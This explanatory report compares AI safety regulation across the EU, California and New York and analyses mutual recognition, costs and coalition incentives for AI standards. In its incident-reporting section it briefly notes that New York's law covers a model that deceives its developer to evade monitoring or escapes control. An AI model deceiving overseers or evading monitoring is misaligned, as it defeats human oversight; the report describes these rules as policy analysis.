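# Mutual recognition of AI safety standards: coalitions, shared registries and the cost of entry

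## How standards, certificates and recognition fit together

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests, certificates or product rules, so a seller need not repeat the same checks in every market. Governments developed it for physical goods, but the same problem now arises with AI because they are writing different safety rules for systems that firms sell in much the same form everywhere. How much repetition an agreement can remove depends on which parts of the checking each country will accept from the other.

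Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in Paris, New York and Toronto all use the same version.

### From a legal requirement to the right to sell

The process starts when a legislature or regulator writes a legal requirement. Paris is the most demanding of the three markets. *The Digital AI Omnibus*, by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies tools for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk. The Act attaches its main safety requirements to uses in this legal category. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), those requirements will apply to this group of systems from 2 December 2027.

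New York City's rule, Local Law 144 of 2021, is older and much narrower. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The employer bears that duty, whereas the EU puts most of its duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and places it on the market. Canada's federal AI bill died in Parliament, so a customer in Toronto who wants evidence may have to ask for it in the contract.

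Laws of this kind are general, and standards supply the detail. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Committees of experts write standards, internationally under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and in Europe under CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European bodies for a standard to support a particular law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard produced this way is called a harmonised standard. Once the Journal cites it, a firm that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.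 A firm may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself. Most of the harmonised standards for the AI Act were still in preparation in October 2026.

Somebody then has to check the product. This step, called conformity assessment, ranges from a firm's self-assessment through tests and audits to formal certification by an outside body. Even under the more demanding law, the EU's AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own system, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but in Article 43 the new text, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, changes only the paragraph on AI in already regulated products. The Commission can still bring in outside assessors for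 hiring tools later.

So the Toronto company's own file may be enough in Paris, while New York requires an independent auditor. The New York audit covers only bias, which is a fraction of what the EU file must contain.

When an outside body checks compliance, an authority has to confirm that the body is competent. This confirmation is called accreditation, and a national accreditation body usually grants it to laboratories and certifiers based on published criteria. For organisations that certify how firms manage AI, the criteria are in *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, which iTeh Standards summarises. They cover matters such as how long an audit should take and when a certifier should suspend a certificate. The EU procedure for hiring tools doesn't involve accreditation because it has no outside assessor.

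The last step is market access, the right to sell. In the EU, the provider of a self-assessed system signs a declaration that the product conforms and affixes the CE mark. No official grants the right to sell in advance, but national authorities can investigate afterwards.

### What a certificate covers

A customer who asks the Toronto company for "an AI safety certificate" will probably receive one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation runs some part of its work. An auditor who certifies it has looked at how the firm assigns responsibility for AI risks and whether it follows its own procedures, but has not established that the current version of the software ranks women and men fairly. The certificate need not cover the whole firm, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions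 (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the "organisation" in question can be a single department.

This distinction has long applied in food safety. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a joint notice from ISO and IAF, the former world association of accreditors, warns that certifying a firm's food safety system does not certify its food. The firm may still have to recall products, and the certifier has not verified full compliance with the law. The same limits apply to certificates for AI management systems. On legal compliance, the Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act finds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

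A product test, by contrast, covers one version of the hiring tool. The tester runs a set of applications through it and compares how often it selects people from different groups. An update can make the result obsolete within weeks, so the AI Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, with an exception for systems that go on learning in ways the provider planned and documented from the start. Frequent updates are also the best argument for certifying management systems, because a firm whose own rules require it to retest after each update can keep pace with the software, which an outside laboratory cannot do. But a country that accepts foreign ISO/IEC 42001 certificates gets evidence about firms and not about any particular model.

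### Four ways to bridge different rules

Countries whose rules differ can adopt the same standard, accept each other's test results, accept each other's rules as equivalent, or draw up a table that shows how the rules correspond. Adopting the same standard is the most direct remedy. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law. The Toronto company could then prepare one set of documents for every market that uses the text. The laws around the standard would still differ. A common standard may specify how to measure a gap in selection rates between groups but leave each country to decide how large a gap is unlawful, which employers the rule covers and what the penalty is. Two countries can also adopt an identical standard and still each require testing by its own laboratory.

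Two jurisdictions can accept each other's test results while keeping their own rules. A body in Toronto, for example, may test against the European requirements, and European authorities accept its report. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has run a worldwide arrangement of this kind, replacing two older ones for laboratories and for certifiers. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another's work, and those that pass treat each other's accreditations as reliable. The arrangement's weakness is that regulators are not parties to it. The organisation urges them to refer to it in their laws, but until they do, they can ignore a foreign report. Customers may also have their own preferences. In BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the British certifier advertises accreditation for this one standard from British, Dutch and American bodies, although the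 system is meant to make one accreditation enough.

Regulators must accept foreign test results when their governments have agreed to this in a mutual recognition agreement. In such an agreement, each party undertakes to accept specified tests, certificates or, more rarely, rules of the others. *Recital 127* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, favours accepting results from assessment bodies outside the EU if the bodies meet the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with their country. It also tells the Commission to pursue such agreements. For hiring tools, however, an agreement about certificates would achieve little at present, because the EU asks for no outside certificate that Canada could supply, and a European self-assessment would not meet New York's requirement for an independent audit.

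A country can go further and accept the foreign rule itself. In a decision of equivalence, one jurisdiction finds that another's rules achieve the same result as its own, and the other need not reciprocate. When both do, this is mutual recognition of rules. The classic example is the European Court of Justice's decision in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). The Toronto company could then sell in Paris by complying with Canadian law alone. Both sets of rules would stay as they were, so employers in the same city could be using tools that meet different levels of protection.

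The least ambitious way to connect frameworks is a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one onto those of another. Howell and Ifayemi made one for the non-profit Partnership on AI in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. It compares the documentation that eight policy frameworks require from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. They found few serious conflicts, mainly because the frameworks were still too vague, and expected more once detailed rules arrived. A firm can use a crosswalk to write one document instead of several, but the table has no legal effect, and every duty it lists remains in force. Crosswalks also go out of date as policies change. In January 2025, for example, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the policies Howell and Ifayemi discussed.

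### Cassis de Dijon and the courts behind it

The liqueur case shows how many institutions and procedures the recognition of rules can require. Rewe-Zentral, a company in Cologne, wanted to import a blackcurrant liqueur that French shops sold at 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German rules set a minimum of 25 per cent for fruit liqueurs, so the federal spirits monopoly told Rewe that it could not market the drink. Rewe went to a German tax court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether such a minimum fell under the Community treaty's ban on measures that have the same effect as import quotas.

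Germany defended the minimum strength partly on health grounds, arguing that weak drinks build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court replied that German shops already sold many weak drinks and that people dilute many of the strong ones anyway. Germany also argued that weaker liqueurs would compete unfairly, because tax makes alcohol the most expensive ingredient. If every state had to admit whatever was lawful elsewhere, it added, the lowest minimum in any state would become the standard for all. The Court thought that a label giving origin and strength would keep trade fair, but it did not really answer the point about the lowest standard. Howell and Ifayemi raise a similar concern about AI, warning that efforts to align documentation could settle on a lowest common denominator.

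The Court concluded that there was no valid reason to keep out drinks "lawfully produced and marketed" in another member state. States could still block a product where a national rule was necessary for effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. In October 1980 the Commission sent the member states a letter, the *Communication from the Commission concerning the consequences of the judgment* (1980), and the principle spread from liqueur to goods in general.

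This result depended on the courts rather than on goodwill between France and Germany. A private company could challenge its own government's rule before an ordinary court, that court could refer the question to a higher court that both countries had accepted, and the higher court's ruling bound Germany. Where the exceptions left barriers standing, the Community could also pass common legislation. From 1985 its "New Approach" limited that legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Canada and the EU share no such court. If French authorities rejected a Canadian assessment of the hiring tool, the Toronto company could not go to a judge whose ruling on the treaty bound both governments.

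The Court's remedy is also hard to transfer to hiring software. It relies on buyers reading a liqueur's label and deciding for themselves, but a job applicant does not choose the ranking software and often does not know it exists. A regulator who accepts a foreign rule on hiring tools therefore accepts it on behalf of people who cannot protect themselves as a drinker can.

### What WTO members owe each other

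Beyond the EU, the closest thing to a common framework is the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It uses "standard" only for voluntary documents and calls mandatory rules "technical regulations".

Its firmest obligation is non-discrimination. Under Article 2.1, a member must treat imported products no less favourably than like products from home or from any other country. A country may therefore set a strict rule for hiring tools, as long as the rule is no stricter for Canadian ones. Article 5.1 applies the same idea to conformity assessment, giving foreign suppliers access to tests and marks on the same terms as domestic suppliers "in a comparable situation". Countries that accept each other's certificates can reject an outsider's certificate because they doubt the body that issued it, but rejecting it purely because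 of where it came from would be hard to defend. Article 10.7 also requires at least one of these countries to notify other members of an agreement that may significantly affect trade, and encourages the group to consult with those who want to join.

Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective such as safety. A regulation that has such an objective and follows the international standard is presumed, subject to rebuttal, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The exception for ineffective or inappropriate standards is broad, and a government could invoke it with an argument like the Commission's complaint that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit the AI Act. The agreement also defines an international body as one open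 to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so a standard that ten governments wrote without letting others take part would be hard to count as international.

The agreement's language is weaker on recognition itself. Under Article 2.7, members are to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, if they are satisfied that those rules fulfil the objectives of their own. Under Article 6.1, they are to accept the results of foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible", even when the procedures differ, if they are satisfied that the assurance is equivalent. Governments may first need to consult about the lasting competence of the foreign assessors, for which accreditation counts as evidence, and they may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. Under Article 6.2, members should design their own procedures to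 make such acceptance practicable. Article 6.3 only encourages members to be willing to negotiate formal mutual recognition agreements. At each step the importing country judges whether it is satisfied. Only another government, not a company in Rewe's position, can bring a dispute at the WTO.

Software raises a further difficulty because the agreement covers products but not services. An AI component inside a machine crosses the border with the machine, but the Toronto company rents out its tool over the internet, and it is unclear from the agreement's definitions whether that is trade in a product or a service. Recital 127 of the AI Act cites the agreement as the reason for seeking recognition, which suggests that it is relevant here. A government that wanted to refuse foreign assessments of an online hiring tool could still argue that the agreement does not apply.

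## Finding where rules differ and what the differences cost

Before two governments can accept each other's checks, someone has to work out which checks they have in common. Firms need to know this too. According to Faveri and colleagues, companies are unsure which AI frameworks and standards to follow, whether state or provincial rules apply to them, and which outside checkers to hire.

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) broadly compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom under seven headings, including objectives, regulators, ethics and key risks. Broad comparisons like this help ministries find common ground, but a firm about to release a product needs to know whom a rule covers, what it requires, how compliance is tested, what evidence to file and by when. Recognition also happens at this practical level, because a country can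 accept a foreign test report but not a foreign objective.

Frontier models are a better case for comparing rules than the Toronto hiring tool, because the laws in the tool's three markets barely overlap. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all apply to them. New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law.

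### Three laws for the same models

The table's EU column follows *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026. The California column follows KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the New York column follows the amended text on the New York State Senate's website.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
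| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models from 10^23 operations; main safety duties from 10^25, or by designation | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California |
| What it requires | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reporting | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
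| How testing works | Internal or external evaluation; a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer's own assessment; it discloses any role of outsiders | As in California |
| What firms file | Technical documentation, incident reports | Framework and model reports online; risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Similar papers to the Department of Financial Services, plus owners and contacts |
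| By when (incidents) | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger |

Coverage under all three laws depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for the EU's main safety duties to apply but only about an eighth of the American threshold.

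CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). On that count, the EU's main duties apply to about six times as many models as California's law. The count of three is probably too low. It includes nothing from Anthropic, whose Mythos model worried the White House enough that spring for officials to consider government review before release. Outsiders have to estimate training compute, and New York doesn't include it among the details developers must publish about each model.

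The American laws also contain a revenue test. In New York's text, the test only decides how much a developer must do, though CSIS treats it as a condition of coverage. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The clause on civil penalties applies only to these large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it.

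New York counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a model and another 2 × 10^25 on improving it has therefore exceeded the threshold. The EU has a different safeguard, which lets its AI Office designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk and so trigger the full set of duties.

The laws are closer on what developers must do. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including voluntary ones, and found that all of them call for a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. However, they differ in the risks they cover. New York's law covers catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or crimes that a model carries out largely unsupervised, or a model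 that escapes control. The EU's code of practice adds risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Clauses that look identical can differ. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that satisfies New York would almost certainly satisfy California, but the reverse is less certain.

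None of the three laws requires a developer to let an outsider test its model. The EU's code comes closest, requiring firms that sign it to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find qualified people. Lawmakers in California and New York removed outside evaluation from their drafts. Illinois kept a version, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. KPMG describes this as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, so it is closer to certifying a management system than to testing a model.

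Much of the outright duplication comes from filing. Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to one office in California and another in New York, by default every three months in both states. New York also requires a disclosure statement listing the developer's addresses, major owners and three contacts, renewed at least every two years. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without it, which makes the statement the nearest thing to a licence in the two American laws. However, New York accepts a model report that is part of a larger document, such as a system card the developer already publishes.

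Reporting deadlines differ widely but are fairly easy to manage. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and someone dies as a result. The developer has 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. Under the EU's code, it has ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A firm that reports everywhere within 72 hours meets all of these deadlines, unless a continuing danger to life triggers the 24-hour rule.

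The definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. A violation of fundamental rights can be a serious incident in the EU without being one in either state. New York requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody was harmed. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The serious incidents CSIS lists for the EU are harms, disruptions and breaches.

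### Checking which text is in force

A comparison of these rules has to start from the statutes, because summaries go out of date or leave things out. CSIS says SB 53 starts in January 2027, but it took effect on 1 January 2026. For Illinois, CSIS describes a typical reporting period of 15 days, while KPMG gives 72 hours. KPMG's table shows no administration fee for New York, although the state's statute makes large developers share the cost of running the law. The table also lists the disclosure statement only for Illinois, so a compliance officer who relied on it could miss a New York filing due on 1 January 2027.

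New York's law has changed since it was first signed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor first signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In November the state opened registration and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That month, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second act that would include independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing power. If it passes, New York's rules will diverge from California's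 again.

Congress could remove the differences between states by overriding their laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though one issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft described in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so a developer has to prepare for both states' rules. Both states do let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead, if a suitable one appears.

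### What duplication costs

Once the comparison shows how much of the work is common, the cost of repeating it follows from simple arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of markets, *C* the cost of one assessment and *s* the share of the work that every market requires in the same form. Then the firm pays:

- with separate assessments, *n* × *C*
- if all markets recognise the common part, *C* × (*s* + *n* × (1 − *s*))
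- with full recognition, *C*

Suppose a firm needs an assessment in each of five markets, each assessment costs 30,000 euros, and 70 per cent of the work is common to all five. Separate assessments cost 150,000 euros in total. If the markets recognise the common part, the firm pays 21,000 euros for it once and 9,000 euros in each market for the rest, or 66,000 euros in total. If they recognise the whole assessment, the firm pays 30,000 euros.

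The first 84,000 euros of savings comes from no longer doing the same work five times, which takes away no one's protection. Full recognition saves the other 36,000 by dropping checks that four of the markets required and the firm's own market did not. A government that quotes the whole 120,000 euros as the cost of red tape is therefore counting some of its own safety rules as waste.

The result depends heavily on *s*. If only 30 per cent of the work is common, recognising it still leaves a cost of 114,000 euros. For the two American laws, *s* is probably near the top of the range, since they share definitions, thresholds and most documents. A firm that also enters the EU must assess risks to society, which a file for California need not cover.

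Ten states that want to recognise one another need 45 bilateral agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), 90 one-way decisions of equivalence, or one multilateral arrangement. An eleventh state would have to negotiate ten more bilateral agreements or join the multilateral arrangement. But two states can sign a bilateral agreement as soon as they are ready, while a multilateral text may have to wait for the slowest of the ten.

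### Published estimates

According to reports in October 2026, the European Commission estimates compliance costs at 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system, a range that includes the 30,000 assumed here. Applying the formula to this range gives a cost of 119,250 to 202,000 euros for five separate assessments, or 52,470 to 88,880 euros with recognition of the common part. These figures are rough at best, because they assume that every market is as expensive as the EU, and it is unclear which Commission document the range comes from and what it includes.

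When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the main dispute over its cost was about what an estimate should include. Mueller, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system would pay up to 400,000 euros. He also expected AI investment to fall by almost 20 per cent. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied that the 31 billion probably came from applying a 17 per cent compliance cost to all AI investment. The study assumed that only 10 per cent of AI systems would bear the cost. CEPS also objected that Mueller had left out the study's allowance for work that firms would do without the law.

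That reply deals with the total for the economy better than with the figure for a single firm. Mueller's figure included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left it out because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already had one. Both could be right about different firms, since a maker of medical devices probably has such a system and a start-up with six employees probably doesn't. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, added that the Commission had ignored second-order costs, such as small firms deciding not to invest in AI.

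The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group, that puts annual operating costs at 300,000 euros, with more than 200,000 for certification and 100,000 for personnel. The certification cost would not apply to a provider that assesses its own system, as the maker of a hiring tool may do.

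None of these larger sums should go into the formula as *C*. A firm sets up a management system once, and much of it can serve every market, so multiplying 400,000 euros by five would exaggerate the duplication. The exception is a system that qualifies in one market but not in another, which could happen if the EU insists on its own quality management standard while others accept ISO/IEC 42001.

Compliance costs look small beside the cost of frontier models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, or €70,000 to €1.34 million on an investment of €100 million. The study used the strictest version of the rules then under negotiation, and it argued for tougher requirements. Complying with five regimes at the top rate would cost less than 7 per cent of the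 investment, even if none of their requirements overlapped. Duplicated costs are therefore a weak argument for mutual recognition of frontier-model standards. They matter more to a firm with a hiring tool, and most of all to small firms.

### Evidence from trade in goods

Cost estimates don't measure whether recognition increases trade, or who loses by it. For *Regionalism in Standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2008) built an industry-level database of regional agreements on standards and compared their effects on trade between members and with other countries. Both harmonisation, where members adopt one standard, and mutual recognition increased trade between members. Harmonisation could reduce exports from excluded countries, especially to markets that had raised their standards in the process. Mutual recognition helped trade more evenly, unless restrictive rules of origin limited the benefits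 to goods made in member countries. Under those agreements, members traded more with each other at the expense of other countries.

An AI coalition's equivalent of a rule of origin would be a clause that recognises certificates only for systems developed by members' own firms. A Kenyan developer that paid for a test in one member country would then still have to repeat it in the others. The study covered physical goods, so it gives little indication of how large these effects would be for software used over the internet.

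### Which differences to keep

Some differences reflect what each society will tolerate. The EU treats violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but the American states' frontier AI laws do not. An agreement that let Californian assessments satisfy EU rules would settle that disagreement in California's favour without a vote in Europe.

Differences between rules can also work as experiments. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls the state a test bed for governing frontier models, and CSIS makes a similar case for the states in general. Some ideas have already failed politically, such as the requirement in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, that developers be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes it. But political failure is little evidence of whether a rule would have made anyone safer. The Illinois audits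 could provide better evidence from 2028, but the same few companies operate in all three states, so any improvement the audits bring will also show up in California and New York, leaving no unaudited group for comparison.

A third reason for variety is that regulators can all make the same mistake. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order has been revoked, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois still use its threshold to define their scope. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could capture routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If they are right, all three states will miss the same model. The EU's lower threshold offers some protection, and its power to designate models regardless of compute offers more. Other governments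 benefit only if the EU shares what it finds.

These reasons suggest testing each difference by asking what would happen if both sides adopted one version. If someone would lose protection, or a regulator would lose information it uses, the difference may be worth its cost. The difference is wasteful if both versions lead to the same information and decisions.

New York's 72-hour deadline is justified if its officials act on reports within days. If they read them a month later, California's 15 days would do as well. New York's law requires the office to review incident reports, but its section on reporting sets no deadline for the review. Separate quarterly risk summaries are more clearly unjustified, since one document could go to both state offices. New York has a reason to ask for its list of owners, because the list contains information that California does not collect in this way, but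 a third state that wanted the same list could get it from New York.

The gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American states' threshold of 10^26 greatly affects which models the rules cover. If the EU adopted the American threshold, around fifteen models, by Epoch's count, would no longer be subject to its main safety duties unless the AI Office designated them individually. If the American states adopted the EU threshold, their laws would cover several times as many models, and developers would have to decide whether those models pose any catastrophic risk.

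## Choosing the first members and giving others a reason to join

Once governments know which differences they could drop, one of them has to act first. A state that adopts a common standard early pays for new forms, staff and tests, but benefits little until other markets accept its test results. Whether others follow depends on what divides them. Some groups of governments want a common standard but disagree about whose to use. In other groups, all agree that strict rules would be better for everyone, but each would gain by having laxer rules than the rest. Recognition helps a good deal with disputes over whose standard to use, but it can intensify competition to have the laxest rules.

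### Two reasons why states fail to agree

Suppose the EU and Canada have each built their own format for bias tests on hiring tools, but both want a single format. The table lists the EU's number first, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | Canada uses the European format | Canada uses the Canadian format |
|---|---|---|
| **EU uses the European format** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **EU uses the Canadian format** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

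Once they share a format, neither side gains by leaving it, because its payoff would drop to 1. They disagree only about which format to share. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power usually settles such disputes. He studied radio, satellites and telecommunications, where states had much to gain from coordinating but wanted different arrangements. A powerful state could influence who took part in the talks and who moved first, or change the payoffs with threats and favours in other areas.

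The EU has moved first on AI by writing its requirements into a law for anyone who sells there. Some American firms would like the US to lead instead. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for the US to lead any international effort on standards at a G7 meeting in June 2026. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly said that the US could.

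Mutual recognition makes it matter less whose format is adopted. Suppose each side keeps its own format but accepts reports in the other's, and that this is worth 2.5 to each. Canada then has no reason to switch to the European format, which would give it only 2, and the EU has no reason to switch to the Canadian one. The total is 5, the same as with a shared format. This depends on the two formats measuring roughly the same thing. If only one format compares selection rates between men and women, the side that uses it loses that check when it accepts the other side's reports.

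The payoffs are different if strict testing slows down a country's developers while much of the protection goes to people in other countries.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by being lax whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is strict and 1 instead of 0 if B is lax. B is in the same position, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both being strict.

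If a strict state accepts certificates from a lax one, the lax state's developers keep their head start and get easier access to the strict market, so the reward for laxity rises above 4. Recognition helps only if strict states reserve it for one another. Suppose recognition is then worth *r* to each of them, and they impose a penalty *p* on a lax state. Two strict states each get 3 + *r*, and one that turns lax gets 4 − *p*, so both stay strict if *r* + *p* is greater than 1. With *r* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.7, for example, a state gets 3.4 by staying strict and 3.3 by turning lax. But two lax states still have no reason to change, because the first to become strict would drop from 1 to 0.

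Report formats, definitions and filing deadlines mostly belong with the first table. Requirements that slow development, such as outside evaluation before release, are closer to the second. Where a rule applies also matters. New York City's bias audit covers employers in the city whichever tool they buy, so the Toronto company gains nothing there from laxer rules at home. A rule about training models, by contrast, applies only to developers who train them in that territory, not to foreign competitors who train elsewhere.

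Some of the most serious risks arise before a model is sold. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He cited a letter in which the country's AI Security Institute pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A certificate required for market access would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

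### When joining starts to pay

Suppose it costs a state 6 to join a coalition, and each existing member adds 1.5 in market access. A state that joins when there are *n* members gains 1.5 × *n* − 6. With two members it would lose 3, with four it would break even, and with six it would gain 3. Each state that joins also makes joining more attractive for the next, so four members is a tipping point beyond which the coalition can grow without further persuasion.

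Founders need a slightly larger group. In a coalition of four, each member has only three partners and loses 1.5. Five founders break even, and six gain 1.5 each. If states decide one at a time and look only at the current membership, none will start, even though each member of a coalition of twenty would gain 22.5. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only once a set number of states have ratified it, so that no state has to bear the cost before it has enough partners.

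Some states are more attractive partners than others. If the EU's market were worth as much as four ordinary members, the next state would break even with the EU as the only existing member. If the cost of joining fell from 6 to 3, two ordinary members would be enough.

Oil tankers are the classic example, discussed by the economist Scott Barrett in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and pump it out, mixed with oil, before the next loading. Early rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. The MARPOL convention of 1973 and its 1978 protocol required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in port can see. The convention needed ratification by fifteen states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it took effect in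 1983. As more states enforced it, tankers without separate ballast tanks could enter fewer ports, so owners had more reason to build ships that met the standard.

An AI coalition could copy the entry-into-force clause. It could also choose a requirement that inspectors can verify, though that would be harder. A regulator can easily check whether a competent outsider has signed an evaluation of the model on sale, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer watched for dangerous behaviour during training.

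The comparison has limits. A tanker keeps its ballast tanks wherever it sails, but a software firm can switch on a safeguard only for customers in member countries, or keep a product out of the strict markets. Evaluation before release probably spreads more easily beyond member countries, since the developer pays for it once and can use the findings for the same model everywhere.

Opening the market to outside firms also weakens their governments' reason to join. If members accept one another's laboratory reports on any firm's system, a Kenyan firm can sell in every member state after one test, but Kenya's government then gains less by joining. A coalition could keep its market open to all firms and reserve other benefits for member states, such as recognition of their own laboratories, a vote on the standards and confidential incident reports. These are worth less than market access, so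 the tipping point would come later.

### Penalties for staying outside

Such benefits may be too small to persuade a state that gains a lot from lax rules. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem in climate policy, where each country benefits from the others' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own. He modelled a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model, the only stable coalitions without penalties did little more than countries would do anyway. Small tariffs were enough to sustain a large coalition that made much deeper cuts.

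His club has two advantages that an AI coalition would lack. A carbon price is a single number, so members can see whether a country has met it, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how strictly a country oversees AI. Tariffs also bring in revenue and can benefit the countries that impose them. A government that shuts out a leading AI model mainly hurts its own businesses, so its threat to do so is less believable.

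*International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms or individual models. To be certified, a state would have to meet international standards for overseeing civilian AI, but it would still regulate its own developers.

Trade restrictions would give jurisdictions a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them. Under the proposal, both measures could be a condition of certification. Each new member would then impose its own restrictions on outsiders, so the penalty *p* would grow with the coalition.

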